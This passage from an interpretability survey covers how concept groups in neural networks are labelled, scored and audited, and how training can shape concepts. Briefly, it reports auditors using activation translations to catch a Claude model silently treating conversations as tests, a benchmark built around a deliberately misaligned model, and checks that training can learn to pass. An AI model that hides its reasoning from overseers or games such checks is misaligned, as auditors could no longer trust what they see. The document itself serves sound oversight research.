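The advantage grows with the number of items, because log *n* increases slowly. For 98,304 features in 20 groups, *nk* is almost two million, while the second row's program would need on the order of 11,500 questions. The number of groups matters more than the number of items. According to *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016), even good similarity information cannot reduce the number of questions below the order of *k*², so sorting features into thousands of groups still requires a very large number of questions.

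These results assume that every answer is right. *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (Mazumdar and Saha, 2017) studies answers that are wrong with probability *p*. If *p* = ½ − λ and there is no similarity information, *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* gives a method that needs on the order of *nk* log *n* / λ² questions. With the borrowed 13% error rate, λ is 0.37, and the expression comes to about a million for 1,000 features in 20 groups. That is about twice the number of pairs, so at this size the bound doesn't guarantee any saving over asking about every pair.

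Asking again whether two items belong together may not help. *Optimal Clustering with Noisy Queries via Multi-Armed Bandit* (2022) assumes that the same pair always gets the same answer, as it would if a misleading example fooled everyone. Under that assumption, a program has to compare an item with other members of the group and combine the answers.

Polysemantic neurons cause problems here, as in any grouping without overlaps, because truthfully answering "yes" for each of two concepts would merge their groups. Raters need a third answer, such as "partly", or the program should compare features instead of neurons.

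Pairwise questions are most practical for small repairs. If a group of 20 features mixes dog faces with wheels, a person can compare one dog-face feature with each of the other 19. If the group contains only those two concepts, the features that match it stay and the rest form a second group. This takes about three minutes at ten seconds per question. Merging two coherent groups takes one question.

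## Using language models to check groups

Language models can do much of this routine work. For every group on a list, they can read the examples, write a label and take an intruder test. Patel and colleagues had a model describe and sort 585 features for about 60 cents, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, 98,304 features would cost about $100, compared with about $71,000 for paid raters to score one label for each. The two jobs differ, but the gap is so large that the accuracy of the model's judgments matters more than their price.

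### Writing a label and scoring it

The usual procedure comes from a 2023 project at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey this method and its successors. It has four steps:

1. A program runs a large collection of text through the network and collects passages that strongly activate the neuron.
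2. A language model reads these passages and writes a label, such as "dog breeds".
3. A second model, the simulator, receives the label and a passage without its activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In an invented example, the passage is "The old spaniel chased a red ball". The neuron's activation is 8 on "spaniel" and 0 on the other six words. The simulator predicts 9 for "spaniel", 2 for "chased", 3 for "ball" and 0 for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.93.

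In 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns. A simulator that tends to predict high values for unusual nouns would score well on any neuron that responds to unusual nouns, whatever the label. One way to detect this is to give the simulator another neuron's label and see how far the score falls.

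Simulation also takes a lot of compute, since a passage of 32 tokens requires 32 predictions from a fairly large model. Paulo and Belrose describe two tests that take less. In detection, the model only predicts whether anything in the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the program highlights some of the text, and the model predicts whether the highlighted part activates the feature. Fuzzing therefore better tests whether a label identifies where the feature activates. If a feature responds only to the word "tablespoon", the label "recipes" could score well on detection, but it would not help a model choose between "tablespoon" and "oven".

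Results have improved since then. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. This estimate and the 2023 scores come from different networks and use different definitions of success, so the difference between them does not reflect progress in labelling alone. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, also warns that the new percentage depends on how many weak activations the audit includes.

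Some of the apparent disorder in neurons came from the labelling tools. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to respond to unrelated text. Often it was responding because the word "boat" came next, but the labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. A rater who relied on that tool might have marked a sound neuron as a mistake.

### The same test for people and models

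Paulo and Belrose gave people and models the same intruder test so they could compare them fairly. Each question showed five 32-token passages with some words highlighted. Four of the passages activated a given feature, and the fifth activated only other features. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The researchers themselves were the human raters, and they answered about 10 to 20 questions for each of 105 features from a small language model. Their average accuracy was 64%, rising to 78% for passages with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

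Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, answered 50 questions per feature. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so the two sets of scores mostly agreed on which features were easy to recognise. In a smaller test with 40 features, the correlation between two human raters was 0.87. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. These three figures are rough because each rater answered only three to five questions per feature.

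The choice of model made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged only 27% accuracy and had a correlation of 0.52 with people. The four stronger models had correlations of 0.76–0.84 with people and 0.80–0.90 with one another.

The human scores were noisier than the models' scores. If a rater's true accuracy on a feature is 64%, a score based on 15 questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With the 100 questions that each model answered in this comparison, the standard error is about 5 points. This difference would lower the human correlations even if people and models made exactly the same kinds of error, so the lower correlations alone do not show that the strong models share errors that people do not make.

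Developers also can't choose a pass mark from a high correlation alone. A model that always scored 20 points below people would correlate perfectly with them and still reject many groups that people would accept. Claude tended to rate features as less interpretable than the human raters did. Developers would therefore need to set the pass mark using groups that people have also scored. Scores that are too low would mainly waste human time, because people would recheck groups that were fine.

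Paulo and Belrose also compared several automatic scores with the human intruder scores:

| Automatic test | What it requires | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | Comparing passages with a small model | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Judging highlighted text from a label | 0.77 |
| Intruder test | Finding the odd passage out of five | 0.75 |
| Detection | Judging whole passages from a label | 0.48 |

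Example embedding tests a feature without using a label or a large language model. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a program checks whether passages that activate the feature are closer to one another than to other passages. Paulo and Belrose first had to train the small model on similar examples. Without this training, the correlation was only 0.42.

The small model would save a lot of reading. An intruder test with 50 questions contains about 8,000 tokens of passages per feature, or almost 800 million for 98,304 features. That would cost only about $800 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, but example embedding could make repeated checks cheaper.

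The wording of the task can change a model's verdict on the same features. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare two kinds of autoencoder, one trained on single tokens and one trained on averages over a whole turn of conversation. When the model used the features to identify a turn from among ten, it was right 95% of the time with the single-token features and 74% with the averaged ones. But when asked which features described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged ones 77% of the time. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have missed the other autoencoder's advantage.

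### Replacing activations with predictions

If a label fully describes when a feature is active, replacing the feature's real activations with values predicted from the label should hardly change the network's output. Paulo and Belrose tried this in 2025 and reported mostly negative results.

Using labels to predict which features are active is hard, partly because most features are inactive most of the time. The autoencoders in the intruder study have about 32,000 features, of which 32 are active at once. Suppose a model's predictions are right 99% of the time for both active and inactive features. It will find nearly all 32 active features, but it will also wrongly mark 1% of the inactive ones as active, or about 320. About ten of every eleven features it marks as active will therefore be wrong. The same predictions would score 99% in a detection test with equal numbers of activating and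 other passages.

The predictions would also have to match the strength of each activation, since a feature for "dog" may activate much more strongly on "spaniel" than on "paw".

The negative result is therefore stronger evidence about labels than about groups. A group can respond to one recognisable concept while a short label leaves out exceptions and differences in strength that the network relies on. The simulator can also misapply a good label. In either case, a person who approves the label has approved a summary of the group that the network does not use in its computation.

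A developer could apply the same idea to one important group at a time. The program would replace only that group's activations with predictions, measure how much the network's error rises, and compare that with the rise when the group is switched off. If the two rises are about equal, the predictions preserve almost nothing that the network was using.

### Translating activations into text

Newer methods train a language model to read activations directly. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Activation Oracles, from December 2025, extend this training to about a million examples and a wider range of questions. Barez notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that they generalise better to unfamiliar cases, including further-trained versions of the original model. With such a tool, a rater could ask "Is this text about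 a dog?" and get an answer based on the activations.

A language model's answers about a network are hard to trace. Predictive Concept Decoders compresses the network's activations into 16 active concepts, then predicts the network's behaviour from those alone. A person who doubts an answer can look at the concepts behind it, although those concepts need checking too.

A model can also label a feature without seeing any examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a model that writes an explanation from the feature's direction alone and can label new features without further training. Because this label does not depend on a selection of passages, comparing it with one written from top-activating examples would be useful. If the two labels clearly differ, a person should look at the feature.

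Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further and translate a whole activation into a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction error

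‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

as small as possible, and trains the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but they still became more informative during training on three Claude models. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model appeared to treat a conversation as a test without saying so in its answer. The auditors confirmed these cases with independent methods.

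A description can allow a good reconstruction without explaining the activation. Suppose the activation comes from the end of "The dog chased the". The reconstructor started as a copy of the same model, so a description that only repeats these words would let it produce a very similar activation. A rater would learn what the text was about but not how the model represents it or what the model will do next. The first stage of training may encourage such descriptions. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step.

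One way to test a description is to check whether it reveals information that the model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers who each have one of nine native languages. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 phrasings, giving it either the essay or descriptions of a few activations. If the descriptions lead to better answers than the essay does, they probably reveal something that the model represents but does not report. The writers' native languages are on record, so the answers can be checked, which is rare in this field.

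Developers need to adapt these methods before using them early in training. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of a network after 1% of its training cannot yet write sensible descriptions. A separate decoder might help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a single decoder that explains activations from several different models. It receives a question and the activations but not the original text, so it cannot read the answer from the text. It is less clear whether such a decoder would also work across checkpoints, because many features change direction sharply early in training.

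Anthropic already uses translations of this kind on finished models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. The team therefore wants to improve and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. These methods can already help catch problems that reading the output would miss, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

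That assessment concerns misbehaviour by finished models, which is a different task from judging concept groups. But developers have less experience with half-trained networks, so there is little reason to trust the same tools more on them.

### Errors that models share

A language model may approve a bad group because it has learned the same mistake as the network it is checking. Suppose a group responds both to nurses and to women in general. A person looking for bias would probably object, but a language model trained on similar text may have learned the same association and rate the group as coherent.

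Using a very different model as the checker would reduce the risk of shared errors, but it may make the explanations worse. Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations explain them better than outside models do, so the best explainer may also be the model most likely to share the errors.

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 13% of wrong groups. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses 4.6%. But if all three models miss the same 10% of wrong groups and their other mistakes are independent, the vote misses 10.3%.

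Fluent labels can also hide errors. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write labels that are too broad, and that labels can change with the prompt or the model. As with human raters, the checker can detect an overly broad label only if the test includes passages that fit the broad label but not the narrow one.

Nobody knows the correct label for most groups, so a model's label can't be checked against it. Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors and whether corrections based on them work. Another option is to plant errors and test whether the checker finds them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which automated investigators had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with access to natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools. For concept groups, a developer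 could move a few wheel features into a dog group and see whether the checker notices. But planted errors are often more obvious than natural ones, so a checker that finds 95% of planted errors may find a much smaller share of natural ones.

When a language model tests every group on a long list, some meaningless groups will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a brain-scanning study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to test them against.

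### Models screen every group, people audit a sample

A reasonable division of labour is to have models check every group and people check a random part of the models' verdicts. The order of the steps matters:

1. The developer chooses the checking model, its instructions and the pass mark, and then leaves them unchanged.
2. The model approves or flags every group.
3. A program draws one random sample from the approved groups and another from the flagged groups.
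4. Experts judge the sampled groups without seeing the model's labels or verdicts, since people tend to agree with a label they are shown.

The next table gives an invented example for 98,304 groups. It assumes that the experts are always right.

| Model's verdict | Groups | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 450 |
| Flagged | 8,304 | 300 | 60 | 1,661 |

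An estimated 2,111 groups, or 2.1% of the list, are wrong, and the model flagged about 79% of them. Without the model's verdicts, the experts would have needed about 2,600 random checks instead of 1,300 to estimate the overall error rate equally well.

The share of wrong groups that the model flagged is much less certain than the overall rate, because it depends heavily on the five errors found among the approved groups. With 95% confidence, the model approved between about 150 and 1,050 wrong groups. Even if the estimate for the flagged groups were exact, the model could have caught between 61% and 92% of the errors. An audit of only the flagged groups would measure false alarms but not the errors the model missed.

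Reviewing all 8,304 flagged groups takes longer than the audit, at about 415 hours if each group takes three minutes. A stricter pass mark adds to this work, while a more lenient one leaves more errors among the approved groups. The audit shows how many errors each choice would leave, if the program has stored the model's scores as well as its verdicts.

The experts need more evidence than the model had. If both see only the same top-activating passages, both may make the same mistake, and the audit will count it as agreement. The experts should also see passages with weaker activations, text from other sources and, for important groups, the results of interventions. Without interventions, the audit can show that the model judges coherence and labels well, but not that the network uses the groups as their labels suggest. Even if its error rate is low, the model may still misjudge a rare,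 dangerous group.

The audit result applies only to the checker and checkpoint tested. A new version of the checking model may make different mistakes, even if it is better on average. A later checkpoint may contain more complex groups that are harder to judge. Either change requires a new sample, though the experts can reuse their old judgements of the same passages to test a new checker.

The model's verdicts also become less useful for finding errors after a round of corrections. Suppose developers repair all 1,661 wrong groups that the model flagged. The 450 wrong groups that remain are all ones it approved, and it will probably approve them again if it rechecks them. The list will then look almost free of errors, although about a fifth of the original errors remain. People should therefore take most of their next sample from the approved groups.

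## Shaping groups with a few human labels during training

The checks described so far start with whatever groups training produces. Developers could instead choose a few concepts in advance and train the network to represent each one in a known place. People would then know where to look for "dog" at every checkpoint, without having to search for the feature or match it with an earlier one. This requires labelled examples and an extra training objective alongside the task.

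### Anchoring one colour

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this idea on a very small autoencoder, with about 260 to 410 weights and biases depending on the version. It takes the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, compresses them into a representation of four or five numbers, and reconstructs the colour from that. The autoencoder is the network under study, not a tool for inspecting another one.

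The aim was to place "red" along a direction **v** chosen beforehand, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Four mechanisms shape the representation **z** of each colour:

- **Normalising** divides **z** by its length, so that every colour lies on a sphere of radius 1 and only its direction carries information.
- **Separating** keeps colours from crowding together. For each pair of colours in a training batch, it adds a penalty of (**z**ᵢ · **z**ⱼ)^100. The penalty is 0.37 when the cosine similarity is 0.99 but only 0.00003 when it is 0.9, so it affects only colours that nearly coincide.
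- **Attracting** pulls examples with the label "red" towards **v**, with a penalty of 1 − **z** · **v**. The penalty is zero when the two directions match and 0.5 when they are 60° apart.
- **Repelling** pushes all examples, labelled or not, away from a place that the developers want to reserve. One version penalises the square of the reserved coordinate, and another penalises any direction within 90° of a chosen one.

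Normalising is a fixed step in the network. The other three add to the quantity that training minimises:

total = reconstruction error + λ₀ × separation + Σ λₖ × (attraction or repulsion *k*)

The weights λ determine how much each term matters. The attraction term applies only to labelled examples, so an unlabelled red does not count as "not red". People can therefore label a few clear cases and ignore the rest.

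Some concepts, such as hue, need more than one direction. Hues form a circle, so Fraser and Wielopolski also tried confining vivid colours to a plane by penalising their coordinates in the other dimensions. The network then arranged the hues as a colour wheel, although nobody had specified their order.

### Few labels and a changing schedule

A formula supplied the labels, imitating an unreliable human rater. Each time a colour came up in training, its chance of receiving the label "red" was

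0.08 × (*r*(1 − *g*/2 − *b*/2))^8

where *r*, *g* and *b* are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 1. Pure red therefore received the label only 8% of the time, and an orange with half the maximum green received it 0.8% of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 examples in a training run had the label, or 0.09%.

The labelling was less sparse than that percentage suggests, because the data contained only 512 different colours and each one appeared about 188 times. By the formula, roughly 30 of the colours, or 6%, would have received the label at least once. A language model is trained on far more varied examples and may need many more labels to learn where a concept begins and ends.

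The weights λ changed during training. In the version designed for deleting red, strong repulsion first cleared the reserved dimension. Attraction became dominant around step 200 of 1,500, and repulsion had faded almost to zero by step 750. Fraser and Wielopolski explain in their poster for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that early repulsion acts while the representation is still malleable. This fits the idea that networks lose flexibility as they train, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

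No fixed set of weights worked well in any of the experiments. The researchers adjusted the schedules by hand while watching how the representation developed, so the method needed much more human attention than the 83 labels alone. In their earlier post, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, they also tried introducing the colours gradually, but training on all of them from the start gave better and more consistent results.

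### Suppressing and deleting red

Once red has a known place, people can intervene there without searching. Suppression changes the representation while the network is running:

**z**′ = **z** − α(**z** · **v**)**v**, where α = max(0, **z** · **v**)

If red lies exactly at (1, 0, 0, 0), suppression removes it entirely. A colour with a similarity of 0.6 to **v** keeps 0.24 of its component in that direction, and a colour on the opposite side of the sphere does not change. Deletion permanently sets to zero every weight that writes to or reads from the reserved dimension. The network then rescales what is left to length 1.

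The table shows how much each intervention increased the mean squared error in reconstructing a colour. Before the interventions, the error was 0.00 for every colour listed.

| Colour | Attraction only: suppress | Attraction only: delete | With repulsion: suppress | With repulsion: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

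Replacing pure red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give an average error of 0.33. The results are close to these values, so the interventions removed most of what the network needed to reproduce red.

In the network without repulsion, cyan lay opposite red along the same dimension, so deleting that dimension removed both colours. Repulsion prevented this by pushing other colours out of the dimension and away from the direction opposite red.

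The method also worked for a concept with several dimensions. When the researchers confined vivid colours to a plane and deleted both its dimensions, reconstructions lost their hue, while black, grey and white stayed almost unchanged.

These results come from selected networks. The researchers trained 60 networks for each experiment, kept those with the best trade-offs between several measures, and reported the one whose intervention was most selective. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The selected networks scored 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for deletion. Across all 60 runs, suppression averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02), but deletion averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15). Suppression is therefore likely to be more reliable than deletion for a developer who can train a large model only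 once.

Colour is also an unusually easy subject because similar colours have similar numbers and anyone can calculate how red a colour is. People would find it much harder to agree on which passages show "deception", and the concept could be in any of a language model's many layers. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages and applying a weak pull to every word in them, but they have not tested this.

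### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, impose more structure. The network first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and then calculates its answer from that list alone:

input → concepts → answer

A network that identifies animals might first score an image for "floppy ears", "fur" and "hooves". If it wrongly gives a dog a high score for hooves, a person can set that score to zero and see whether the predicted animal changes.

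The original versions of these models need a label for every concept on every training example, so 100 concepts and 10,000 photographs require a million labels. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 0.4 cents per judgement, and at that price a single set of labels would cost $4,000. They also found a 23% error rate, so it would be advisable to collect repeated judgements. Later versions of the models need fewer labels or discover some of the concepts automatically.

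The effect on performance depends largely on the list of concepts. If the list leaves out something the task requires, the network has to do without it or encode it in the value of a listed concept, which researchers call concept leakage. A value named "sports" might also carry information about a person's gender. Changing that value would alter the answer as expected from the network's arithmetic, but a rater who saw only the name would misunderstand why.

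### A language model with named concepts

The largest test of this approach is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens, as they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It fills in hidden words within a block of text, whereas most language models always predict the next word.

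Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module divides its internal state *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known part is a sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The discovered part has about 100,000 more, unnamed directions. Guide Labs found that one of these responded to British spelling and another to "you" in six languages. The last step, which turns this state into word scores, uses only multiplication and addition, so each part's contribution to a score can be calculated exactly. In an invented example, a score of 6 for the word "ball" might consist of 3.5 from known concepts, 2 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

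The three parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would still add up if someone shuffled all the names, so the exact sum does not show that the names are right.

Human labelling on this scale was out of the question. At 0.4 cents per judgement, asking one person about one concept in each of the 11 billion passages of training text would cost $44 million. Madsen and colleagues used models instead:

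1. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages.
2. A program clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the resulting concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to passages and then labelled the whole training text.

The labels are loosely relevant to the text. A language model rated their relevance on passages held out of the smaller model's training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted any rating of 2 or higher as a success.

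Each label covers a whole passage without identifying the words it refers to. The model estimates a concept's activity *k*ₜ at each hidden word, and training compares the label with

1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

which is the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the values for three words are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.93. The model can therefore satisfy the label "dog" by responding strongly to one word, which may or may not be the word about the dog.

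Early in training, the researchers often replaced the model's estimates with the labels because the estimates were still unreliable. They did this less often as training went on, so that the model had to rely more on its own estimates. Two further terms trained the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones missed and discouraged duplication between the two sets.

### Costs of the three methods

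| Method | Labels | Size of network | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | Under 0.1% of training examples per concept | About 260–410 weights and biases | None visible for the seven colours listed |
| Original concept bottleneck | Every concept on every example | Introduced for classifiers, with no fixed size | Depends on whether the list covers the task |
| Steerling-8B | Machine labels throughout the training text | 8 billion parameters | Average benchmark score within about 10% of similar models |

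The models compared with Steerling-8B had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the comparison does not isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module. They found a small difference in how performance improved with compute, and no sign that the module reduced performance more at larger scales. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

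The researchers kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it, though removing it would have forced every prediction through the concepts. By their measure, the known and discovered concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to word scores. This figure includes the discovered concepts, so the share that people can read by name is smaller.

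### Reserving weights for labelled material

Developers can also use gradient routing to give a concept its own weights. The whole network processes each example, but examples with a certain label change only a reserved set of weights. Developers can later switch those weights off to remove what the network learned from the labelled material.

People need to label only the material they want to confine to one part of the network. If half the texts about dogs have no label, though, the rest of the network can learn about dogs from them. The effect of removing that part on performance depends on how much other material needs the same knowledge. For example, a network that stores everything about dogs in one part may do worse on texts about wolves once that part is removed.

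An untested forum proposal would divide the network more strictly. Every layer would have a separate slice of neurons for each named concept, and a smaller language model would identify the concepts in each example. Only the matching slices would run, both in training and in use. For a text about a dog in a car, the network would use the "dog" and "car" slices and divide their combined input by two to keep activations at a similar level. The proposed starting point is chess, where slices could stand for pieces such as knights and bishops, followed by games that involve deception. According to the proposal, a superintelligent system might still fool such a method.

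This design would need a label for every example, even after training, and a wrong label would switch on the wrong part of the network. It also wouldn't force the "dog" slice to represent only dogs. The slice could learn anything that helps with texts about dogs, including grass, leads and the names of vets. Its activity would show that the smaller model had found a dog in the text, which people could learn directly from the smaller model.

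### Training neurons to match their labels

*A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI*, another untested forum idea, lets the network form its neurons first and then trains them to fit their labels. A language model would label the neurons in one layer and predict how a neuron with each label should respond. Training would push the real neurons towards those predictions, then the layer would be frozen and the process repeated on the next one. The process might start at a later layer, because early layers may be hard to describe.

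According to the proposal, this would take a lot of compute, and a label based on a few examples can miss something important. Training would then remove the neuron's unexplained behaviour, even if the network needed it. To limit the damage, the proposal includes adding some neurons that need not match any label. The network could also use these neurons for anything the labels don't cover, so people would have to inspect them most carefully.

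One commenter objects that a neuron's activations can correlate well with a concept without revealing what the neuron does in the computation, so most of the work of understanding the network would remain. Others expect the method to reduce performance, which would lead developers to choose more powerful models. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried the method.

### What a label proves after training

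When a network has learned to respond to "dog" in a chosen place, people know that the place carries information about dogs, but not whether the same information is also somewhere else. In the colour network, normalising helps rule out a second copy. If red matches **v** exactly, all its other coordinates must be zero, so there can't be another copy at that point in the network. With a similarity of 0.9, however, the rest of the representation still has a length of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. In a language model, information can also travel through other layers.

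Deleting a concept can also leave traces. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that an input with a deleted concept may have an unusually small representation before normalising. Someone could use this to detect what the developers removed, and perhaps to recover it.

Labelling only some concepts also leaves the others unchecked. For example, nobody had labelled cyan, and deleting red destroyed it. People might not have noticed this in a network with more than seven colours to test.

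A check also loses value as evidence once training has used it as a target. Suppose half of all groups are sound, and 90% of sound groups and 20% of faulty ones pass a check. A group that passes then has an 82% probability of being sound. If training rewards groups for passing, and 80% of faulty ones now pass while still being faulty, that probability falls to 53%, almost the same as the 50% for a group that hasn't been checked.

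*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that responds to exactly one arbitrary token. This neuron has a single meaning by some measures but gives people no useful information. The essay also warns that a network might satisfy such a measure on easy inputs but handle difficult ones in a less readable way.

A forum post about Guide Labs' model *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The model's structure partly addresses this objection, because the concept values are used to calculate each word score. The objection is stronger when applied to the concepts' names, because training pushes the value labelled "dog" to match that label but also to carry any other information that improves predictions.

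Such problems can appear late in training. In this run, the measured overlap between known and discovered concepts rose sharply in the final third of the main training stage, even though one training term was meant to keep it low. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing reliance on the model's own estimates and to hiding too many words at once. Their small trial runs had shown no such effect, so a check early in training or in a small model would not have revealed the problem.

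### Tests to keep out of training

A held-out test should use new examples and get its labels from a different source than the training labels. Madsen and colleagues tested how well Steerling-8B recognised concepts in new passages, but the same model labelled both the training data and the test passages. If that model confuses dogs with wolves, Steerling-8B can score well by learning the same confusion. A few hundred passages labelled by people would be a better test, especially if they include near misses and kinds of text that the training labels did not cover.

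The researchers also asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept's direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No training term directly rewards this match, so the ratings are better evidence about the names than the measures that training optimised. However, the language model saw each name first, which may have biased its ratings upward.

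People could repeat this test without seeing the name. Madsen and colleagues used a similar procedure to check the concept list. Nine people tried to name concepts from words that were unusually common in each concept's passages, and they found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. In a later round covering 34 concepts, raters who did not know where the names came from gave the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results suggest that the names describe the text. To test whether they also describe the network, raters would need to see the words that the network's own directions promote.

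Interventions remain informative if training has not rehearsed them. After the main training stage, the researchers added the directions of 72 random concepts to Steerling-8B's internal state and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
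| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering with the directions clearly changed the text, which is evidence that their names fit, but it also made the text worse. The method worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model had never encountered such interventions in training, and added a steering phase to the next stage. That may make the model easier to control, but passing the same test afterwards would be weaker evidence that the concepts had formed as intended.

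The result of an intervention meant to test a concept's name should also depend on that name. Guide Labs reports that controlling concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 80% to 29%. Part of the method copies the whole pattern of concept activity from the reply "I cannot help with that". Copying the pattern could produce a refusal even if every concept in it had the wrong name, so the result is stronger evidence of control than of understanding. Guide Labs says it has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

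Developers can test whether a concept is also stored elsewhere by deleting the part of the network reserved for it and training a simple classifier to detect the concept from what remains. If the classifier does much better than chance, the network has kept some of the information, though it may not use it. Developers can also retrain the network briefly on examples of the concept. If it relearns the concept much faster than a network that never learned it, the deletion was probably incomplete. Neither test works as well if developers have already trained the network to pass it.

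Choosing between networks, as Fraser and Wielopolski did, has a similar effect to training. A developer who adjusts a schedule until the raters approve is also selecting for approval. The developer should therefore hold back at least one set of examples, and preferably a separate group of raters, until after choosing the final network.
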